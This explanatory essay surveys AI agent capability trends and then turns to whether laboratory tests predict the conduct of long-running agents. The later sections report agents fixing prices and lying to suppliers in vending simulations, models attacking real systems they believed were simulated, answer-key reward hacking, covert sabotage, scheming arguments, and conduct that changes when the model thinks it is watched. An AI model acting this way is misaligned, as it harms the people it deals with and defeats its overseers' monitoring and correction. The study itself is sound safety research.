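Many of these errors could leave the trend largely unchanged. If METR had overestimated the human completion time for every task in the suite by a factor of two, correcting the error would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time the same. An error confined to long tasks would distort the trend more, because it would affect only recent models. If METR had overestimated the length of just its long tasks by a factor of two, correcting that would remove one of the eight doublings since GPT-4 and raise the average doubling time from 4.6 months to 5.3, which would still be very fast improvement.

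Follow-up work by METR found similar exponential growth in other areas, though from very different levels. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while those for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A flaw specific to the software tasks would be unlikely to produce similar growth in several kinds of work.

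Progress has also surprised people who follow it closely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* is by a METR employee who published forecasts for 2026 on January 14. Within about a month, the software engineering forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

### Do the tasks resemble real work?

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the benchmark is almost no help in judging whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic, that a program scores them, and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people drawn from its own circles. The last objection mainly affects the level of the horizons, since all the tasks would look longer if those people were slow. The other two also cast doubt on the trend.

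Automatic scoring matters especially for agents trained with RL. A program that can score a task can also supply a reward, so developers train agents on tasks like METR's. METR acknowledges that to build automatically scored tasks that don't overestimate real-world ability, it would have to make more realistic training environments than the AI companies do.

A developer could even train a model specifically to score well on METR's benchmark. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most tasks between one minute and 16 hours come from a collection called HCAST, whose creators published a description of each task. Relatively few of those tasks take people several hours, so training on similar ones could raise a model's horizon considerably. This doesn't prove that any company has done so. But even without such a plan, models will improve more on METR's tasks than on work that nobody can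 score automatically, because companies train heavily on programming and cybersecurity.

When METR rated its tasks for messiness, it found that agents did worse on the messier ones but improved on them at a similar rate to the cleaner ones. Todd concludes that AI is on track to manage messy tasks too, only later. That is reasonable for tasks within the range METR tested, but none of them was as messy as original research. Automatic tests can also miss problems, such as a program being too badly organised to maintain. In another follow-up, METR found that success fell substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of using these tests.

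A task's length may also be a poor guide to its difficulty outside METR's suite. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Higher-paid jobs should generally take longer, so METR's method would predict lower success on them, and METR has no explanation for the discrepancy.

Some jobs are short only for the person who usually does them. Epoch AI asks why agents with one-hour horizons haven't taken over writing emails, most of which take less than an hour. A shop owner may need only five minutes to answer a supplier because she remembers last year's dispute and knows what she can afford. A stranger might first have to spend an hour reading old messages. METR's tasks avoid this difference in background knowledge by including all the information needed, and METR compares its human times to those of a new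 employee or freelance contractor.

### Why 50%?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. A shop that sends half its orders to the wrong address, for example, won't stay open. He also objects that nobody has data for success rates of 95% or 99%.

METR chose a 50% success rate partly because horizons at higher rates are hard to measure. It estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in every range of lengths, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of errors in their instructions or tests, no model could succeed more than 98% of the time, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

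Even the 80% horizon can be misleading. METR's curve has only two adjustable parameters, so results at one end affect the curve at the other. If a new model matches an old one on short tasks but solves more of the longest ones, the fitted curve becomes flatter and may cross 80% at a shorter length, which lowers the model's 80% horizon even though the model did no worse at any task length.

The success rate an agent needs depends on how easily someone can check the result and how much harm a failure would do. An agent that finds a cheaper supplier half the time is useful if the owner can confirm the price with one phone call, but an 80% success rate is far too low for paying wages. A longer horizon also doesn't reduce the need for supervision proportionally. METR notes that an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure may take a person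 longer to fix.

### What happens on real tasks at OpenAI?

Companies that use agents in their own research can see how the agents do on tasks that nobody designed as a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents completed researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight.

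Results varied greatly by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Tasks completed by the agent alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
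| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

The spread is larger than the improvement since March, so the overall success rate depends heavily on which tasks researchers give the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks are assigned. The rate would go up without any progress if researchers stopped giving agents tasks they were bad at, and it could go down if researchers came to trust them with harder ones.

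OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains how the company made its earlier estimates. An AI system classified each task's outcome, and difficulty was based on how long a person would probably have taken. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If those were mostly the complicated ones, the published rates are too high. The report also found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

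Researchers at OpenAI find the agents useful. In one internal poll, 27 out of 28 said they would rather work with the newest internal model than have both a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. They work for the company that makes the model, but their use of it is consistent with their answers. In October, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices.

One can compare these results roughly with METR's trend by fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two ranges of task length, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as their midpoints:

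| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The length of task that agents complete with 50% success doubles at close to METR's rate of once every 131 days (4.3 months). The length they complete with 80% success grows far more slowly, because success rates rose proportionally more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success against task length.

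However, the estimate of slow growth at 80% is sensitive to small changes in the results. If success on the longer tasks had reached only 33% in October instead of 35%, the same calculation would put the 80% horizon at 24 minutes and its doubling time at under eight months. Slightly worse results would look like much faster progress, which is the quirk in METR's method described above. The calculation also has to extrapolate far below two hours, so measured success rates on tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would be much better evidence.

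### Are benchmarks thirty times too optimistic?

The writer Ramez Naam made a more detailed comparison in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026). He finds that agents inside OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. For Google, which published similar data when it released Gemini 4 Argon, he puts the figure at nine minutes. He calculates that benchmark-based estimates of these task lengths are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google.

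Those multiples imply benchmark horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google. Both are estimates that Naam derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. The longest 80% horizon he takes from METR's own chart is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Using that figure instead reduces the gaps to factors of 15 and 27.

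Models improved between the spring and October, so the difference between nine hours and four may not be a mistake. But METR had already stopped trusting measurements above 16 hours at 50% success, so nobody knows whether the rule of thumb still holds for the newer models.

Another part of the gap may come from whose work is timed. METR's testers see a task for the first time, and an expert who works on such problems every day could be up to ten times faster. If a tester needs four hours to fix a fault in an unfamiliar program, METR counts it as a four-hour task, even if the company's usual programmer could fix it in 24 minutes.

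| Benchmark figure at 80% success | Gap to OpenAI's tasks | Gap to Google's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index | 33 times | 41 times |
| Extrapolated, with experts ten times faster | 3.3 times | 4.1 times |
| METR's four hours | 15 times | 27 times |
| METR's four hours, with experts ten times faster | 1.5 times | 2.7 times |

Ten is the largest value Naam gives for this factor, so the second and fourth rows show the smallest gaps that could remain after the correction. The correction also makes sense only if the companies' estimates describe their own experts. OpenAI writes of hours of "human work". If its classifier estimated how long an ordinary programmer would take, the two scales would already be similar and the larger gaps would need no correction. Having some of OpenAI's researchers do METR's tasks, and some of METR's testers do OpenAI's, would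 show how large the correction should be.

Unclear requests also lower success in real work. Suppose a share u of requests is so vague or mistaken that no agent could fulfil them. Overall success is then

$$P_{\text{real}}(t) = (1-u)\,P(t)$$

If u is 15%, an agent needs to succeed at 94% of the remaining requests to reach 80% overall. With β = 0.86, this cuts its 80% horizon to a fifth, but its 50% horizon by only a third. If u is 20%, the 80% horizon falls to zero no matter how capable the agent is. A small share of bad requests can therefore produce a large gap at 80%.

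Naam raised his figure for OpenAI to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. The 33-fold gap remains after this adjustment, so such requests can't explain it unless the allowance was too small. He doesn't say that Google's nine-minute figure was adjusted in this way, so unclear requests may account for more of that gap.

Together, these corrections suggest that benchmarks overstate ability by less than the gap of more than 30 times implies, but they don't close the gap. Even the most generous estimate, which relies on a measurement from the spring and the full tenfold correction, puts real performance below METR's figure.

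### A lower level or a slower rise?

Naam also claims that agents are improving more slowly in real work. He finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. Agents will reach today's estimated benchmark level on real tasks in less than two years if real-world horizons double every 131 days, but in about eight years if they double every 19 months.

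The evidence for a lower level is much stronger than the evidence for a slower rise. METR's messier tasks, its judgements of whole pieces of work and the companies' internal data all support a lower level. The evidence for a slower rise is only a few months of data from one company, which changed its method between the September and November reports. That result also depends on the success rate chosen, since the same company's figures at 50% rise about as fast as METR's trend.

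Slow growth at 80% could still be real. As agents become more capable, researchers may give them vaguer requests, which would hold back the 80% horizon most. A rising share of hopeless requests would both shorten the horizon and slow its growth, while a constant share would only shorten it. If the share rose, an owner could give the agent more and more ambitious jobs but still couldn't leave it alone with small ones.

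Other recent evidence of fast progress comes mostly from tasks that are easy to score. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) in October 2026 as a year earlier. The finding applied to easily measured tasks, so it doesn't show whether the models' ability to choose what to work on also began improving twice as fast.

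### Do agents keep making progress as the budget grows?

A time horizon measures whether an agent finishes a task. The owner of an open-ended project also wants to know when to stop paying the agent and hire a person. METR's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value only below that budget.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, 82 improvements have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated from interviews and an AI model's assessment that people need about 16 hours for each further 1% gain. At $150 an hour, each gain would cost roughly $2,500, though METR considers the figure very uncertain.

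METR had six models continue from the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and running the model. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, which would pay for 22 hours of a person's time.

The better agents found some cheap improvements, then fell behind people as spending rose. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could go into the project, though many weren't very original. People had already made the program more than 20 times faster, so few easy gains were left, and agents might do better in a less developed project. These six models are also older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the results may understate what agents can do now.

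### Tasks that need judgement

METR has begun to add tasks that a program can't score. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 included a limited-budget version of the speedrun and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). In METR's larger update of November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

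Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

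*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

These tests don't rule out rapid improvement. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations and newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The scale has no units, so one can't use it to calculate a doubling time or predict when an agent will produce an evaluation that METR would use. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

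## Do laboratory tests show how long-running agents will behave?

An agent skilled enough to run a shop may still cheat its suppliers. Developers look for such misconduct before they release a model, mostly in simulations that last minutes or hours. In a real shop, the agent would work for years, handle real money and make many decisions that nobody checks. Some researchers argue that, for a capable enough agent, no test can be both safe and informative.

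### Why most rewards favour keeping options open

Suppose a shop can close for good, or stay open and later settle permanently as a café, a bookshop or a grocery. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four endings in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward goes to an ending that requires staying open. So an agent that looks far enough ahead will keep the shop open in three quarters of these assignments, although none of them was designed to favour staying open.

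Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions R:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

V*_R is the highest expected return for reward R, and the other terms convert it into an average reward per future step. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1 and γ is close to 1, an open shop has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three such numbers, while a closed shop has a power of 1/2. Switching an agent off resembles closing the shop because it leaves only one ending, so for most rewards an optimal agent would avoid being switched off.

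The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent follows the best possible policy.
- The options that one action leaves open include a matching copy of the options that the other leaves open.
- "Most" gives equal weight to every rearrangement of the rewards among the states, whereas developers choose rewards deliberately.
- For results about where the agent ends up in the long run, the discount factor must be close to 1.

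An action that leads to more power also isn't always optimal more often, because gaining that power can be a detour. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal less often.

Critics reply that trained networks are not optimal. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the results to policies whose return is slightly below the best possible. If imperfect choices lower the shop agent's return by at most 0.1, staying open is still worth at least 0.65 on average, compared with 0.5 for closing. But an agent that is nearly optimal in training can be far from optimal elsewhere, like the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin. The theorems also describe the best policies for a given reward, and training may produce a different policy.

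### Can an agent be too capable to test?

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, apply a similar worry to testing. Their argument has five steps:

1. The agent plans far ahead to get as much reward as possible.
2. People can withhold the reward, so the agent would get more if it could stop them from doing so.
3. A sufficiently capable agent would find a way to do this if it had the opportunity.
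4. A test that offers a real opportunity is dangerous, because the agent may take it.
5. A test that offers none is uninformative, because the agent may recognise this and behave well until a real opportunity comes.

Cohen and his colleagues extend the argument from RL agents to long-term planning agents in general. They conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from Cohen's own research centre, emphasises that rules must account for systems that nobody can test safely.

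The last two steps do not cover the case where an agent believes a fake opportunity is real. A test of that kind is both safe and informative. The argument therefore depends on the agent being able to tell fake opportunities from real ones, which researchers can investigate. The first step is also disputable.

### Does reward become the agent's goal?

Turner, whose theorems seem to support Cohen and colleagues, disputes their first step in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In policy-gradient methods such as PPO, training changes the network's parameters θ roughly like this:

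$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\hat{A}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here α sets the size of each change. The reward affects the update only through the advantage Â, which determines how strongly training reinforces an action the agent has already taken. The agent doesn't need any information about the reward for this to work. An agent rewarded for selling good coffee may end up pursuing good coffee or happy customers, or just following a routine that sold coffee during training.

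Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* only if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. If the task is eating pizza, such an agent would rather get the reward without eating than eat the pizza without reward. Ordinary reward hacking doesn't show that a model is a reward optimizer, because a model that stores a test's answers in advance may be trying to get reward, or it may just have learned that this is a way to complete such tasks.

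The essay covers only model-free training, in which the algorithm doesn't plan with a model of the world. AlphaZero, by contrast, searches for moves that it predicts will lead to good results. A network trained with PPO, a model-free algorithm, could still learn to plan, and it might then plan how to get reward.

Anthropic found a few cases that resemble Turner's definition when it reviewed the training of its Claude Mythos 5 model. In one, the model concluded that the correct answer was 7 but submitted 6 because it thought the answer key probably had 6. The model argued its way around a constraint in about 2% to 3% of all training episodes, and guessing the answer key accounted for 15.5% of those. Such guessing therefore occurred in well under 1% of all training episodes, which is much too rare to count as reliably preferring reward.

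Bad rewards can affect an agent's behavior broadly even if it doesn't pursue reward for its own sake. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking. In a simulation based on a real security incident, this version attacked another company in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

### Goals that reach beyond the episode

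A test is least informative when the agent has a reason to pass it. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines when this could happen. Suppose an agent trains on simulated shops that each run for a month. An agent that cares only about profit in that month has no reason to give any up for later influence. But an agent that wants its shop to dominate the city in ten years may behave well in training so that people keep using it and give it more power. Carlsmith calls this *scheming*. Many long-term goals would lead to the same good behavior, so a schemer's test results could look the same as an honest agent's.

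Carlsmith also distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is the natural unit, such as a month of trading. The *incentivized episode* is the period over which training pushes the agent to look ahead. Suppose stock and reputation carry over from month to month, and the developers keep whichever version of the agent earns most in a year. Training then favours investing for the whole year, even though the developers call each month an episode.

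Training doesn't directly reward goals beyond the incentivized episode, but an agent may acquire them in two ways. It may pick up a long-term goal for unrelated reasons, as the CoinRun agents learned to go right. Or training may strengthen a long-term goal because the goal gives the agent a reason to perform well.

Longer episodes would directly reward longer plans, including plans to gather resources or avoid interference, unless developers used a method such as MONA. But developers could also observe and penalise a six-month scheme, which they can't do if every episode ends after an hour. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

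### Price cartels among vending machines

Simulated businesses give agents more time to misbehave than most tests do. In his talk *Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026) says a run of the benchmark lasts about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks he lists. In the Arena version, each agent has its own vending machine at the same location, and the agents can undercut one another, trade and send emails.

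Nobody tells the agents to collude or lie, but both can increase profits. Their instructions do say to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, adds that the Arena instructions threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. An agent could take this as permission to use such tactics, as in a board game that involves bluffing.

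Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to three dollars, according to Futurism. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. Claude World reports that the model got a 40% discount by falsely telling a supplier that it bought exclusively from them.

The next models did not improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than earlier models, and that it showed none of their other deception and earned much less. Petersson links the poor earnings to Anthropic removing a part of training meant to teach business skills. That change might also explain the better conduct, but the models differ in too many ways to be sure.

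Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 started every cartel in five Arena games. In other simulated businesses, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, Fable 5 would exceed Opus 4.8 by this much in only about one in 20 such comparisons. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but the share of its emails that proposed coordination was also more than twice as high.

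| Models | Price-fixing | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Organised a cartel | Lied to suppliers and about refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes, but less often | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Started every cartel in five games | Invented a rival supplier's offer |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined price agreements | Invented rival suppliers' offers |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 | None | All three deceived suppliers |

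TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with competitors and refunded customers a total of $8.54 over six Arena runs.

The last row comes from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games without fixing prices, so a cartel isn't necessary for success. But it kept goods it hadn't paid for, while Grok 4.7 had a written policy of not telling suppliers when they sent an order twice. Four games are too few to show that collusion has ended. If these models formed cartels in a third of games, as Opus 4.8 did in the other simulations, there would still be a 20% chance of seeing none in four.

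### Does it matter if the agent suspects a simulation?

Fable 5 considered not paying a refund because the customer was simulated. Petersson finds this acceptable, since it hurts nobody, but it makes the result hard to interpret because the agent might treat a real customer better.

Suspecting a simulation can also improve an agent's conduct. Opus 4.8 sometimes wondered what penalties the simulation might contain, and it turned down one price agreement because it was risky and probably against the rules. Andon Labs concluded that the model avoided misconduct more from fear of consequences than on ethical grounds. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had given honesty and integrity as its reasons for avoiding misconduct. An agent that fears penalties may behave worse in a real shop if it thinks nobody will find out.

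Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) made simulated tests more realistic by using instructions, tools and code from real deployments. Their measure of how well a test passes for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly. The improved tests were still far from perfect copies of real use.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed models in a fictional research project that they had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. These runs are too few to rule out that suspecting a test makes sabotage much more or much less likely, and a model may also suspect a test without writing it down.

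Agents in real businesses have often been too accommodating, unlike the ruthless ones in simulation. When a customer at a café in Stockholm claimed to have a 99% discount, Gemini explained how to get it applied. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Petersson says that models behave "very differently in real life". But the real and simulated businesses used different models and faced different customers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a model knowing it is in a simulation. Agents can also be dishonest when real money is involved, as the false invoices from Qwen and Grok showed.

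### When models took the real world for a test

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

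The models interpreted their situations differently. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that everything was simulated while publishing harmful software that outside systems installed. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete copy, and stopped when it realised its mistake. Opus 4.7 recognised its target as a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. Anthropic has not yet studied the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6, as closely as the others.

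When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* in July 2026, it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. It now thinks they were biased towards that belief. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the task's history were much more likely to judge the system real. Clearer signs that the system was real made the model mention possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

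Training may have encouraged models to believe they are in a simulation, because many training environments are simulations and a model that assumes this will usually be right. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts, such as guessing passwords on a fake website, by reasoning that it was in a simulation. The rate fell during training, so Anthropic doesn't think training consistently rewarded this behavior.

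Training on impossible tasks, where the model earned its reward by stopping, reduced biased reasoning. Anthropic left the early environments of this kind out of training for the final Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, a version from midway through training averaged 5.2. Further training with more of these environments lowered the average to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

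The incidents look more like recklessness than scheming. Anthropic found no attempts by the models to hide what they had done and no goals beyond the assigned task. The incidents also show that current models can't reliably tell a test from the real world. The argument of Cohen and colleagues requires that a sufficiently capable agent can do this. But the same weakness makes the vending-machine results harder to dismiss, because an agent that mistakes a real customer for a simulated one may treat the real customer as it treated the simulated ones.

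### Do tests make agents look worse or better than they are?

Tests can exaggerate how often an agent misbehaves. When Anthropic recreated the most serious incident in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In all the harmful runs, the model had correctly said that at least part of the situation was fake. The program running the test was also trying to provoke misconduct. Similarly, Lynch and colleagues searched for situations in which models fail. Such percentages are poor forecasts of how often an agent would misbehave in ordinary use.

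Tests can also miss misconduct entirely. Anthropic's pre-release tests showed no sign of anything this severe. None of them had combined conflicting signs about whether the situation was simulated or real with a task that had no permitted solution. That combination arose unplanned in the real incidents, and an agent running a shop for years would meet many unplanned situations.

Some models also seem to change their behavior depending on who is watching. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Before joining a price agreement, Opus 4.8 considered whether another agent would report it. These examples don't measure how much better the models behave when they expect someone to check.

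A model's own explanations can also mislead the checker. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident when it could read the model's reasoning, in which the model insisted that everything was simulated. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of them.

The length of a test matters because an agent may refuse at first and give in later. Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal, even in a simulation, but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". TechRepublic describes a similar change in Opus 5, which recognised that price-fixing might break US competition law but later moved towards it anyway. A test that ended sooner would have recorded only the refusal. Even a constant risk adds up over time. An agent with a 2% chance each week of agreeing to fix prices has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in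 a year.

Misconduct in a test is good evidence that an agent is capable of it, but gives a poor estimate of how often it would happen in real use. A test that finds no misconduct is weaker evidence, especially if the test is short and the agent will work for years.

Andon Labs is trying to make tests both realistic and repeatable by copying a real business, including the agent's history, and continuing it in simulation. Petersson reports that the agents then seem much less aware that they are in a simulation. The company used this method after a radio station run by Gemini played a Nazi marching song at a listener's request. In 25 repetitions per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. A model that refuses all 25 times could still play the song in up to about 11% of cases. The copies are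 most convincing for the first few turns, so they are better suited to testing a single decision than a months-long scheme.
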